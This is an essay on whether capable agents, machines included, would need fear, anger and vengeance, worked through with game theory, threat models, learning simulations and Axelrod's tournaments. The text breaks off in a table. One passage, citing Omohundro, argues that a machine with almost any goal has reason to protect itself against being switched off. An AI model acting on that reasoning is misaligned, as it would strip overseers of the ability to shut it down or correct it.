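# Would Any Effective Agent Have Fear, Anger and Vengeance? The Game-Theoretic Case and Its Limits

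## What the claim says and the concepts it needs

Psychologists have mostly studied fear, anger and the desire for revenge as facts about people and other animals. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, suggests that these emotions may be solutions to problems any agent faces when it lives among other agents. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a wolf, a firm or a computer program. If the game-theoretic view is right, a capable machine with no animal ancestry would still end up with something like fear and anger. Otherwise, these emotions are just how one evolutionary lineage handles those problems, and a machine could do as well without them.

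A thief steals a crate worth $200 from a trader's warehouse. The trader would lose $200 by writing the crate off, but would spend $500 tracking down the thief and recovering it. Many people would go after the thief anyway, and would say afterwards that it was never about the money. Would a capable machine do the same if it ran the warehouse and its only goal were a healthy account? In *Virtue is a grace*, the science writer Matt Ridley (1996) describes a farmer with a similar problem. The farmer wants to keep a neighbour's cattle out of his wheat, but a lawsuit would cost more than the wheat is worth, and the neighbour can work that out too.

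On the figures given, pursuit costs $300 more than writing the crate off, so the machine should let the thief go. But other thieves may be watching. If pursuit deters two more thefts of $200 each, it saves more than it costs, and calculation alone justifies it. The economist Jason Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, makes roughly this point about human honesty: people adjust to the chance of being found out, and calculation can sometimes produce behavior that others attribute to emotion. Pursuit can't deter later thefts if nobody will ever hear of it and this thief will never come back, so in that case it only loses money. Yet a trader whom every thief expected to pursue even then might never have lost the crate.

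### The argument in premises

Written out, the argument for the wider view runs like this:

1. Any effective general agent in a shared world meets dangers, and meets other agents that defect, which means that they take a gain at the expense of a partner who cooperated or would have cooperated.
2. Fear, anger and vengeance solve the problems that dangers and defectors pose.
3. Nothing else solves those problems as well.
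4. So any effective general agent in a shared world would have fear, anger and vengeance.

The first premise is hard to deny if it includes the word "general". Without that word, it would also cover a program that sorts photographs, which has nothing a thief could take. Formal models support the claim that the emotions work, and these models hold under particular conditions. Most of the dispute is over premise 3.

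The essay *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* shows how one could attack that premise, using curiosity as its example. It appears on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI. The essay accepts that people investigate odd things because they are curious, but argues that a mind without curiosity could investigate them too. Such a mind could estimate how valuable a piece of information is likely to be, and set aside some effort for anomalies of no obvious value because such effort has proved useful before. It wouldn't need to care about discovery for its own sake. The essay extends this reasoning to boredom and happiness, and more briefly to honour and friendship.

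It is less clear how far this reasoning applies to anger. Curiosity is useful whether or not anyone knows you have it, because the buried treasure is in the ground either way. A readiness to pursue thieves helps mainly when thieves know about it and stay away, and that benefit is lost once a theft has happened. An agent that weighs each case as it comes can therefore do as well as a curious person, but still lose crate after crate to thieves who have worked out how it decides. Defenders of premise 3 rely heavily on this difference. Their opponents need some other way for a calculating agent to become known for pursuing thieves.

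There is also a gap between the premises and the conclusion. Even if an emotion is the best solution to a problem, something still has to give it to the agent, whether natural selection, training, a designer, or the agent's own rewriting of itself. An agent could also be effective enough with the second-best solution.

### What "having an emotion" can mean

During a talk at King's College London, someone asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, whether AI systems might one day have feelings. According to The Decoder, he answered that they could well have them, and that he saw no reason why they should lack frustration and anger. How strong a claim this is depends on what counts as having an emotion.

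"Emotion" can mean a *feeling*, the conscious experience of being afraid or angry. It can mean a *functional emotion*, a state that a certain kind of situation triggers and that shifts attention, priorities and action as an emotion does in people, whether or not anything is felt. Or it can mean the *human mechanism*, which includes a racing heart, flushed skin and movements of the facial muscles. The psychologist Steven Pinker points out in *How the Mind Works* (1997) that people cannot fully control these muscles at will.

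Engineers who build emotion into machines usually mean emotion in the functional sense. In *Artificial Emotion*, a survey of such work, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) define their subject as integrating emotion states into a system's internal representations and decisions. They add that this does not directly imply that the system feels anything. One of their examples is a robot that senses its battery level and moves more sparingly and cautiously as its power runs down.

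Some disagreements shrink once the different senses of "emotion" are distinguished. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun (2019) held that AI never needed to evolve and so never acquired the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate. Later, as chief AI scientist at Meta, he called emotions an "inseparable component" of the design of future systems, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals*. These statements are compatible because the first concerns a specific drive produced by evolution, while the second concerns states that help a system set goals and grasp consequences.

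The game-theoretic argument could show at most that effective agents would have functional emotions. It rests on payoffs, which depend on what agents do and what others expect them to do. If a trader who seethes and a trader who feels nothing pursue the same thieves with the same persistence, and thieves cannot tell them apart, both lose the same number of crates. The argument therefore gives no reason to favour one over the other. The mechanism does not matter either, since a racing heart and a line of code earn the same return if they produce the same conduct and reputation.

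The game theory directly supports only a *retaliatory disposition*, which is less than even a functional emotion. It is a standing tendency to punish those who do one harm, whatever mechanism produces it. A program with the single rule "if robbed, pursue" has such a disposition, but calling it angry would stretch the word. The case for anger needs the further claim that an agent with many goals and limited attention must have one state that reorganises all its activity when somebody wrongs it. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby make a claim of this kind about people, describing emotions as "superordinate programs" that detect situations, assign priorities and draw inferences. The philosopher Isaac Wiegman, in *Payback without Bookkeeping*, doubts that revenge needs anything so elaborate. He points out that a paper wasp builds an intricate nest, yet it would be a mistake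 to infer an innate blueprint from the nest; a simpler set of adaptations may likewise explain complex emotional behaviour.

Whether functional emotions would arise without a designer is partly a question for experiment. Some researchers have located "emotion vectors" in language models, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to emotion concepts. Others simulate populations of simple agents. In Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?*, Cimpeanu, who worked on a simulation of guilt, suggests that at least the functional side of emotions could emerge in groups of AIs that can mutate or reprogram themselves. Sarita Rosenstock, a philosopher who has modelled the evolution of guilt and was not involved in that work, cautions that simulations rely on many assumptions and that one study cannot support a strong conclusion.

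### Fear, anger and vengeance

The functional sense makes it possible to define each emotion by what triggers it, what it changes and what ends it.

*Fear* is a response to signs of future harm. It draws the agent's attention to the source of the danger, puts safety ahead of whatever the agent was doing, and prepares the agent to flee, hide or hold still. It ends when the danger passes or the agent reaches safety. An agent that knows a bridge is unsafe fears it in this sense only if that knowledge reorders the agent's priorities.

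*Anger* is a response to being wronged, which is narrower than suffering a loss. The trader loses as much when a flood ruins the crate as when the thief takes it, but he has nobody to hold responsible for the flood. Pinker, following the biologist Robert Trivers, describes anger as protection for people whose niceness has left them open to cheating. They classify the act as unjust and want to punish the cheater, by breaking off the relationship or by hurting him. *Frustration, Aggression, and Anger in Leader-Follower Games*, an economic study of situations in which one player moves and the other reacts, treats angry players as people who may give up material gains to punish.

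Anger subsides when the wrongdoer makes amends. One theory that explains this, from *Grammar of Anger* (2017), is that anger evolved to bargain for better treatment, either by threatening harm or by making help conditional. If the thief returns the crate, apologises and stays away, the bargaining has succeeded and anger no longer serves a purpose.

*Vengeance* means harming someone for a past wrong at a loss to oneself, even when no later gain is expected. Strictly, the word names an action, and the matching emotion is the desire for revenge. A past injury triggers this desire, which narrows the agent's aims to making the offender suffer. It ends when the offender has suffered and, unlike anger, may persist after compensation. Pinker writes of relatives of murder victims, in societies all over the world, who imagine finding peace only once they have taken a life for a life. In the warehouse,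 an angry trader wants the crate back and better treatment in future. A vengeful trader would still go after the thief on hearing that the crate had burned and the thief was leaving the country for good.

### Why a trait was selected and what drives it

An argument from advantage could explain vengeance even if the avenger expects no gain, because why natural selection kept a trait is a separate question from what motivates someone with that trait in the moment. Hunger exists because animals that ate survived, but a hungry animal wants food and isn't thinking about survival.

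Pinker applies the distinction to the moral emotions. He argues that people have sincere emotions because those emotions benefited their ancestors, not because they hope to gain from them. The first people to feel gratitude may have prospered because the feeling made cooperating with them worthwhile for their neighbours, without anyone scheming. Similarly, an avenger can have no interest in deterrence and still have inherited the urge from ancestors whom others learned to leave alone. The distinction also explains how the urge can persist after it stops being useful. Pinker notes that people still want revenge in modern states, where police and courts have taken over its function.

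For a machine, training takes the place of natural selection. Training that rewards punishing thieves, because punishment lowers losses over many rounds, might produce a system that calculates when punishment will reduce its losses, or one that wants thieves punished. The two would act alike in most robberies, but in the secret, one-off theft that opened this section, the first would write off the crate and the second would chase the thief. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that language models could acquire useful strategies as goals in their own right, as people did, but says a superintelligence would more likely get the benefits of curiosity through calculation.

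### The prisoner's dilemma and reasoning backwards

Most models in this debate start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In each cell of the table, the first number is your payoff and the second is the other player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
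| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns you 5 and cooperating earns you 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns you 1 and cooperating earns you 0. You do better by defecting in either case, and so does the other player, so you both defect and get 1 each, although you would each have got 3 if you had both cooperated. Game theorists call mutual defection an *equilibrium* because neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. It is the only equilibrium of this game.

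Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile, because a player can answer defection today with defection tomorrow. But this fails if both players know there will be exactly ten rounds and reason backward from the last. Nobody can punish defection after the tenth round, so both defect in it. Both know this in the ninth round, so cooperating then can't earn cooperation in the tenth, and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round and so on back to the first. Two players who reason this way get 10 points each, when they could have had 30 each. This backward reasoning, which textbooks call backward induction, requires a last round that both players can foresee.

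The same method shows the problem with a costly threat. In an example, the thief moves first and the trader second, and a thief whom the trader catches ends up $400 worse off.

| | Trader | Thief |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0 | 0 |
| Theft, trader writes off the crate | −200 | +200 |
| Theft, trader pursues | −500 | −400 |

Before any theft, the trader announces, "Rob me and I will hunt you down." A thief who reasons backwards sees that the trader would lose $200 by staying at home and $500 by pursuing, concludes that the trader will stay at home, and steals. There is also an equilibrium in which the thief stays honest and the trader would pursue any theft. The thief would lose $400 by stealing, and the trader's plan costs nothing because it is never carried out, so neither gains by changing course alone. Backward reasoning rules out this equilibrium because it depends on a pursuit that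 the trader would not choose after a theft.

A threat has this weakness only when carrying it out would hurt the person who made it. Pinker's homeowner who threatens to call the police on a burglar, by contrast, would want to call them anyway. A threat is *credible* if the other side expects it to be carried out when they ignore it, though they need not be certain. If the thief puts the chance of pursuit at p, stealing is worth 200(1 − p) − 400p, or 200 − 600p. This is negative when p is more than one third, so the trader keeps the crate if thieves think pursuit is even slightly more likely than that.

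Promises fail in the same way. Ridley retells a story from the economist Thomas Schelling about a kidnapper who loses his nerve and would gladly free his captive if she agreed not to testify. She promises, and may mean it at the time. But once she is free, she would lose nothing by breaking her word, and both of them know it, so he cannot safely let her go.

People respond to threats that standard game-theoretic analysis treats as empty. *Credible Threats* (2025), an economics paper that combines a theory with an experiment, attributes this response to frustration and anger, and predicts large effects in settings where the standard analysis predicts none. The economist Robert Frank had already proposed that anger makes such threats credible by committing people to punishments they would skip if they acted on calculation alone.

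## The case that any effective agent needs something like fear

The case for fear is simpler than the case for anger because fear helps an agent even when nobody else knows about it. A trader who jumps clear of a falling crate is better off whether or not anyone knows he is easily frightened. This makes fear the one of these emotions we should most expect in any kind of agent. For the same reason, the argument about curiosity also applies to fear, since an agent might get the same benefit by working out the risks and acting on the result.

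### Many goals and little time

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, gave the classic argument that reasoning alone may not be enough. *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) answered the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had complained that computer programs lacked two features of human thought: it is closely tied to emotion, and it serves several motives at once. Simon thought he could produce both features from ordinary components.

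He began with an agent that has several needs but can attend to only a few things at a time. He thought this was true of the human brain, and he also had a more general reason to expect it. Parts that work in parallel and depend heavily on one another need a coordinator, which has to work through its tasks in order. So the agent pursues its goals one after another. It moves on to the next goal when it has reached the current one, when the result is good enough, when time has run out or when everything it knows how to try has failed.

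A queue works well enough if the agent's needs take up little of its time and it can detect each one early. An animal can detect hunger early enough because its reserves usually outlast its search for food. But a lion appears without warning, and an animal that finishes drinking before it tries to escape will be killed. Simon therefore added two requirements. Some process must monitor the surroundings almost continuously while the main work goes on, and it must be able to interrupt that work and switch the agent to a more urgent goal. The agent can resume the old task afterwards or abandon it.

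Simon identified this interruption with emotion. He read the evidence as showing that the change in the brain causes the pounding heart, and he assumed that the feeling comes later still. His theory is therefore about functional emotion. It can also account for panic. An intense, persistent stimulus can keep interrupting the response it set off, so the agent never manages to run away.

*Emotions and desires as interrupts*, a chapter from a book on the causes of suffering, illustrates the interruption with someone who is walking home and planning dinner when a car speeds toward them. Fear is an alarm to the whole system, so the walker stops thinking about dinner and the route home and puts every resource into getting out of the way. A minor or distant threat may never set off the alarm.

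Other agents make alarms more necessary. Simon mentioned flying stones and slipping feet as things that demand a quick response, but he considered other people the most active and important part of a person's environment. As people grow up, they learn to interrupt what they are doing for more and more signs in other people's behaviour. But learning also makes some interruptions unnecessary. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while a practised cyclist can talk and balance at the same time. An experienced salesman finds customers less stressful because he can predict them. Simon concluded that emotion is mainly associated with needs that are urgent, unexpected and unfamiliar. This complicates the case that effective agents need fear, since an agent that had mastered its surroundings would have the alarm but seldom use it.

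In *Why robots will have emotions*, the philosopher Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher (1981) extended the argument to machines. They treated emotions as the result of interactions among motives, beliefs and perceptions, as when the violation of one motive disturbs processes that other motives started. In *Emotions*, a post to an online discussion group, Sloman (1990) argued that intelligent agents with limited resources, many changing motives and an unpredictable world need mechanisms that are "incidentally" capable of producing emotional states. This is a weaker claim than that agents must be emotional to be intelligent. He added that an agent would need further mechanisms for monitoring itself in order to feel those states.

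Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, complained that many readers had taken the 1981 paper to say that intelligence requires emotions, when it said only that the mechanisms intelligence requires make emotions possible. A fast alarm has to be fairly crude, so it will sometimes disrupt sensible work for no good reason, like a smoke alarm set off by toast. The disruption is a side effect that the agent doesn't need. Sloman found a similar mistake in the neurologist Antonio Damasio's argument from patients with frontal lobe damage, who lose both some intelligence and some emotional capacity. The two could depend on a shared mechanism without either needing the other.

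Part of this disagreement is about what "emotion" means. When Sloman denies that intelligence needs emotions, he means states in which one part of the mind interferes with another. If fear is defined by its function, the alarm that stops a robot in front of a speeding car counts as fear, and Sloman agrees that the robot needs such an alarm.

### How sensitive the alarm should be

The alarm also needs a threshold, and the physician Randolph Nesse has worked out how to set it. Suppose an animal hears a noise that may be a lion, and fleeing would protect it completely. If it flees, it loses C whether or not there is a lion. If it stays, it loses D if there is a lion and nothing otherwise. When the chance of a lion is p, the average loss from staying is pD. The animal should therefore flee whenever pD is greater than C, which means whenever p is greater than C/D.

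If fleeing uses 200 calories and being caught is equivalent to losing 20,000, an impala should flee when the chance of a lion is above 1 per cent. Nesse (2018) halves both figures in *The smoke detector principle* and gets the same threshold, because only their ratio matters. Suppose a thousand impalas each hear one noise. Nine hundred hear a soft noise, which has a 0.2 per cent chance of coming from a lion, and the other hundred hear a loud one, which has a 5 per cent chance.

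| Rule | Flights | Expected captures | Total cost in calories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flee | 0 | 6.8 | 136,000 |
| Flee from loud noises only | 100 | 1.8 | 56,000 |
| Always flee | 1,000 | 0 | 200,000 |

The middle rule, which follows the 1 per cent threshold, leads to by far the smallest total loss, although 95 of its 100 flights are false alarms. An observer who saw only the flights might think these impalas were neurotic. Nesse says that 99 per cent of responses will be false alarms. That is true for noises right at the threshold, but the share falls when the signs of danger are clearer. An animal with better hearing, which could tell lions from wind more reliably, could also flee less often and be just as safe.

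Flight doesn't always work. In a contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Nesse gives a more general rule, that an agent should defend itself whenever the defence is expected to prevent more harm than it causes. If an impala that runs from a real lion escapes only 60 per cent of the time, running saves 12,000p calories on average, and the threshold for running rises from 1 per cent to about 1.7 per cent.

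Bateson, Brilot and Nettle (2011), in *Anxiety*, argue that the threshold for responding to a possible threat should depend on how common threats are and how vulnerable the individual is to them. An animal should respond to fainter noises if lions are common, because a given noise is then more likely to be a lion, or if it would lose more from an attack. *Emotions and desires as interrupts* similarly points out that a burglar alarm rewarded only for catching burglars will wake the household every night, while one punished heavily enough for false alarms will never ring.

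Nesse's rule doesn't mention fear, and a calculator could apply it, but fear helps an agent act in time. *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* retells an example in which an impala hears a sound behind a bush, too loud for a mouse but not quite loud enough to be certainly a lion. The impala could get a much better estimate of p by going to look, but it might be killed. A full panic response gets it moving before it understands the situation.

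The rule also depends on the animal knowing what a noise means, which most animals have to learn. In *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, Meacham and Bergstrom (2016) modelled this learning with a fox that digs up burrows. A rabbit is worth 1 to the fox and a badger is worth −1. Badgers occupy a quarter of burrows in a good environment and three quarters in a bad one. The fox starts out thinking the two environments equally likely.

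Each badger triples the odds that the environment is bad, and each rabbit cuts them to a third. After one badger, the fox puts the chance of a bad environment at 75 per cent. Its next dig will lose 0.25 on average, but it digs anyway because what it learns may help it later. Once it has met two more badgers than rabbits, the chance is 90 per cent and the fox gives up. It then learns nothing more, so it never finds out whether it was just unlucky. In a good environment, the chance of ever meeting two more badgers than rabbits is one in nine, and in the model 11.1 per cent of foxes in good environments wrongly conclude that theirs is probably bad. Only 0.2 per cent of foxes in bad environments make the opposite mistake, because a fox that is too hopeful keeps digging and soon meets more badgers.

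These foxes learn as well as possible. Meacham and Bergstrom show that a more optimistic rule would do worse on average, even though it would help some of the pessimistic foxes. So a minority of agents that must take risks to learn can remain too cautious even if they calculate correctly and have no alarm system, faulty or otherwise. Too little caution is also harmful. Meacham and Bergstrom cite studies in which people with low proneness to anxiety have worse long-term survival than people in the middle of the range, partly because more of them die in accidents as young adults.

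### Losses that compound

Nesse's rule adds up gains and losses as if each one left the next unaffected, but many losses do affect later gains and losses. Suppose an agent stakes everything on the toss of a fair coin, round after round, and each toss multiplies its wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so its wealth grows by 5 per cent a round on average. But one win and one loss together turn 100 into 90, whichever comes first. Over a long run, wins and losses come in about equal numbers, so the typical agent's wealth is multiplied by about √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95 each round, a loss of about 5 per cent.

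After a hundred rounds, agents that started with 100 have more than 13,000 on average, but the typical agent has about 0.5. A few enormous winners raise the average, and only about one agent in seven finishes ahead. An agent that stakes just a quarter of its wealth each time typically does far better. Its wealth rises by 12.5 per cent or falls by 10 per cent with each toss, so after fifty wins and fifty losses its 100 has grown to about 186.

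Wealth here can stand for anything that later gains build on, such as body fat, a territory or a good name. Death is the extreme case, because it multiplies everything by zero. If a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing on each crossing, a trader may reasonably accept the risk of crossing it once, but his chance of surviving a hundred crossings is about 37 per cent.

Whether evolution produces this kind of caution depends on the size of the population. Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2015), in *Risk sensitivity as an evolutionary adaptation*, simulated the evolution of strategies for choosing between gambles with equal average payoffs. A preference for the safer gamble evolved only in populations of fewer than 1,000, or in larger populations split into groups of 150 or fewer, and only when the gamble was rare and had a large effect on an individual's success. A run of bad luck can wipe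 out a strategy in a small population, even if the same strategy would do well on average in a large one despite losing many of its carriers.

The same reasoning applies to a program with a thousand copies of itself, or one that its operators can restore from a backup. Losing one copy does it little harm, so D is small and the threshold for alarm is high. Compounding losses give an agent reason to be cautious only to the extent that it can't recover what it loses. The agent also benefits from caution whatever produces it, and in the simulation agents evolved a preference for safer bets without any state of alarm.

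### Fear in machines that learn

*Emotions and desires as interrupts* argues that reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and repeats those that earn reward, is a poor way to learn self-preservation, because by the time the agent finds out that a situation is deadly, it is too late. That is a reason to build in some defences from the start, as evolution did with flight and freezing. In a simulation, though, an agent can die many times, and engineers have been able to study what happens when it does.

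*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes how neural networks that estimate the reward each action will lead to can forget dangers they have learned to avoid. Once such a network learned to avoid a catastrophe, catastrophes dropped out of the recent experience it trained on. It then gradually lost what it had learned about them and ended up in one again. Meacham and Bergstrom's fox also stops sampling the danger, but it stays afraid for life because it remembers its encounters with badgers perfectly.

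Their remedy was a second network that estimates the chance, F, that a catastrophe will follow within a few steps. Ordinarily the learner adjusts its estimate of an action's value towards the reward r it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action open to it next. With "intrinsic fear" it subtracts a penalty:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here s′ is the situation that the action leads to, Q is the estimated value of an action a′ in that situation, γ discounts later rewards and λ sets how heavily the fear counts. The agent therefore learns to avoid situations close to disaster as well as disaster itself. The method helped on small test problems designed to expose the forgetting and on several Atari video games. The word "fear" overstates what the penalty does. It changes what the agent learns to prefer, but it doesn't interrupt what the agent is doing or put one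 goal ahead of another when danger appears, so it is closer to a lasting dread of dangerous situations than to sudden fright.

Later work has developed the theory more than it has tested it. In *Functionalist Emotion Modeling in Biomimetic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2025) proposes a theoretical design with two layers of value, one for harm as it happens, which serves as pain, and one for learned signs of harm, which serves as fear. The agent should drop a learned sign of food when it stops leading to food. But when the agent successfully avoids a danger, the harm never comes, and its absence looks just like evidence that the sign was wrong. Wang therefore makes fears fade slowly. That would prevent the forgetting seen in the earlier networks, but it could leave some agents, like the fox, still avoiding a danger that was never there.

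Some engineers have built emotion into robots' controls. Li and colleagues describe a path planner that adjusts a robot's speed and its distance from objects according to an emotional state. The robot's speed and completion times differed markedly from those of a robot without the emotional state, but this doesn't show that it performed better. They also report sceptics' objection that an emotional module is often irrelevant to the task and adds complexity and computation. Language models are a separate case, since they may acquire representations of fear from the human text they learn from.

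### When the danger is also afraid

Unlike a lion facing a nervous impala, people become more dangerous when the other side is nervous, and so may any agents that watch one another. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He imagined a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but the householder may suspect that the burglar is about to shoot, if only because the burglar suspects the same of him.

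Put numbers on it, with your payoff first in each cell.

| | Other holds fire | Other shoots |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold fire** | 0, 0 | −10, −2 |
| **You shoot** | −2, −10 | −6, −6 |

Both do best if both hold fire, and each would hold fire if they were sure the other would. Let p be the chance that the other shoots. Your expected loss is 10p if you hold fire and 2 + 4p if you shoot, so shooting is better when p is above one third.

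Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that the other person is a killer. That is well below a third, so you should hold fire. But you also think that, if he is not a killer, there is a 30 per cent chance he will shoot because he is frightened of you. The total is 10 per cent plus 30 per cent of the remaining 90, which is 37 per cent, so you should shoot. If he reasons about you in the same way, he should shoot too, and you both end up firing even though you would both have preferred that nobody did.

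Against lions, a sensitive alarm wastes only calories. But against another armed agent who knows how sensitive your alarm is, a more sensitive alarm raises the chance that you will shoot, which gives him more reason to shoot first. Schelling, who was interested in nuclear weapons, thought the remedy was to make a first strike less useful, above all by protecting each side's weapons so that they would survive one. If the loss in the table from being shot at while holding fire is 7 instead of 10, the threshold for shooting rises to two thirds, and a 37 per cent suspicion no longer justifies it. Weapons that survive a first strike also preserve the fear of reprisal that makes deterrence work.

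Two machines that felt no fear but computed p correctly from the beliefs in this example would shoot each other just as surely, because the payoffs and what each expects of the other are enough to make shooting the better choice. Emotional fear can make matters worse by leaving less time to talk.

### Whether a planner could do without fear

An agent that knows the costs can apply Nesse's rule, stake only a quarter of its wealth and stay off the bridge without any state of alarm. It also doesn't need to value survival for its own sake. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to protect itself, because it will probably fail to reach the goal if someone destroys it or switches it off. His example was a chess-playing robot, which can't win games while it is unplugged. A robot that moved out of the way of a hammer for this reason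 would be acting sensibly, but an observer couldn't conclude from this that it was afraid.

The objection works against inferring fear from caution, but it is weaker against Simon's argument, which was about time. *Emotions and desires as interrupts* concedes that an agent with complete information and unlimited computing power might need no emotions, and argues that emotions are useful because both are scarce. *Algorithms for survival* (Bach and Dayan, 2017) makes a similar proposal about brains. Decision theory defines the best action when facing a predator, but the calculation is too large to carry out, so Bach and Dayan conjectured that the brain relies on a set of ready-made approximate solutions, which show up in behaviour as emotions.

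A planner that has ten possible actions at each step and looks ten steps ahead faces ten billion sequences. Checking a million a second would take nearly three hours, and the car arrives in two seconds. A machine a thousand times faster would still need ten seconds. Good planners use shortcuts to avoid checking every sequence, but every shortcut leaves some possibilities unexamined, and these may include the car.

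A sensible planner would foresee that it won't have time to deliberate in an emergency, so it would set up a process that watches for fast-approaching objects and stops everything else when one appears. This is the alarm that Simon described. Critics can fairly reply that the planner could retune or remove such an alarm whenever it liked, while people can't simply decide to stop being afraid. *Emotions and desires as interrupts* gives a partial reason why fear resists such control. The alarm has to stop the current train of thought, so it would be useless if that train of thought could silence it. But this only requires that the agent can't override the alarm during the emergency. A machine could still adjust the alarm afterwards, which people with phobias would like to do but can't do at will.

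It is also unclear how much of its activity a machine would have to interrupt. Ordinary computers run on interrupts, and one of Simon's own examples was a program that paused its memorising to attend to a new syllable on a rotating drum. Nobody would call that program frightened. Human fear interrupts so much because a person has one narrow stream of attention and one body to move. A machine with spare processors could use one to watch the car while the others went on planning dinner. It would still have to stop walking, because its body can't continue along the street and jump clear at the same time. An agent spread over many bodies or servers might need to interrupt only the part in danger.

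A faster machine would sometimes still need the alarm because, according to Simon, the most unpredictable objects are other agents. It might have time to think through everything slow people could do to it, but it would be short of time again among machines as fast as itself.

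## Anger as a rule for punishing defection in repeated and many-player games

Fear protects an agent by keeping it away from danger, but an agent that kept away from everyone who might cheat it would lose all the gains from cooperation. It has to keep dealing with others and make sure that cheating leaves them worse off. In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), Robert Trivers argued that natural selection dealt with this problem in people through a set of emotions, including anger.

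### Birds that bear grudges

Trivers proposed that animals sometimes help non-relatives because the helper benefits if the other animal later returns the favour. Pinker retells an imaginary example from the biologist Richard Dawkins about birds with dangerous ticks. A bird can't peck ticks off the top of its own head, so it needs another bird's help. Birds that groom everyone lose out to cheats that accept grooming and never return it. But a few grudge-bearers, which groom strangers and refuse any bird that has refused them, can spread because they groom one another and waste little effort on cheats.

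This works only if the giver loses little and the receiver gains a lot, the animals often swap roles, and they recognise one another and remember who did what. Few species meet all of these conditions.

Refusing to help again is a weak defence against a cheat who gives something back. Suppose you give up 2 units of benefit to do a favour, and your partner returns 3 when he could have returned 6. He is cheating you, but you are still 1 unit better off than you would be without him. According to Trivers, you have leverage because you could switch to partners who cheat less. He also argues that the contest between subtle cheats and those who try to catch them shaped many human emotions. With gratitude, for instance, how much people want to give back depends on how much the favour was worth and how much the giver gave up.

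### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier. Each of the fourteen entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would each score 600.

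*Tit-for-tat*, the simplest entry, won with an average score of 504. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The top eight programs all avoided defecting first, at least until the last few moves, and no other program averaged more than 401. One of the eight responded to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the game, and it averaged 473, near the bottom of the group. A program that retaliated only after two defections in a row would have won if anyone had entered it.

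Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, came twenty-fourth of 62 entries in Axelrod's second tournament. One opponent, designed to exploit forgiving programs, never defected twice in a row, so it could cheat tit-for-two-tats without triggering retaliation. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod had begun the project believing that one should be slow to anger, but the results persuaded him that it was better to respond to a provocation at once.

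The economist Greg Mankiw heard Pinker connect these results to emotion in a lecture. According to Mankiw's summary in *Is Anger Optimal?*, anger makes people defect against those who have defected, and gratitude makes them cooperate with those who have cooperated. Together the two emotions would lead people to play tit-for-tat without thinking about it.

The tournaments support only part of this idea. None of the programs was angry, so the results show that a rule of prompt, limited retaliation can score well, whatever makes an agent follow it. The results also depend on which programs entered. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a single match, and it won by doing fairly well with almost every program. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024) compares 195 strategies across thousands of tournaments and finds none that does well in all of them. The successful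 ones tend to avoid defecting first, retaliate when provoked and forgive generously, and they also adapt to the strategies they face.

### How likely another round must be

Retaliation deters a partner only if you are likely enough to meet again. Suppose that after every round there is a chance w of another. Nobody can foresee the last round, so the backward reasoning that ruined cooperation in the ten-round game has nowhere to start. Your partner cooperates until you defect and then defects for ever. If you always cooperate, you earn 3 in every round, and your expected total is

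3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w)

If you defect, you earn 5 immediately and 1 in each later round:

5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w)

Multiplying both totals by 1 − w shows that cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, which means w must be at least one half. At exactly one half, both totals are 6. If another round is 90 per cent likely, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. If it is only 25 per cent likely, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting about 5.3, so you do better by defecting even if you are certain the other player will retaliate permanently.

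Tit-for-tat is milder and needs a more secure relationship to sustain cooperation. You could defect against it, cooperate for a round while it punishes you, and then defect again, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. That is worth 5/(1 − w²), which is more than the 3/(1 − w) from steady cooperation when w is below two thirds.

The threshold also depends on how valuable favours are. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* uses a simpler game, in which you lose 1 by cooperating and your partner gains b. The same calculation gives a threshold of 1/b for both rules. If a favour gives the recipient four times what the helper loses, as grooming a bird's head might, a one in four chance of meeting again is enough.

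### What mistakes do

So far, every defection has been deliberate. Now suppose two traders exchange crates every month and both play tit-for-tat. In the second month, an accident spoils the first trader's shipment.

| Month | First trader | Second trader | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
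| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |

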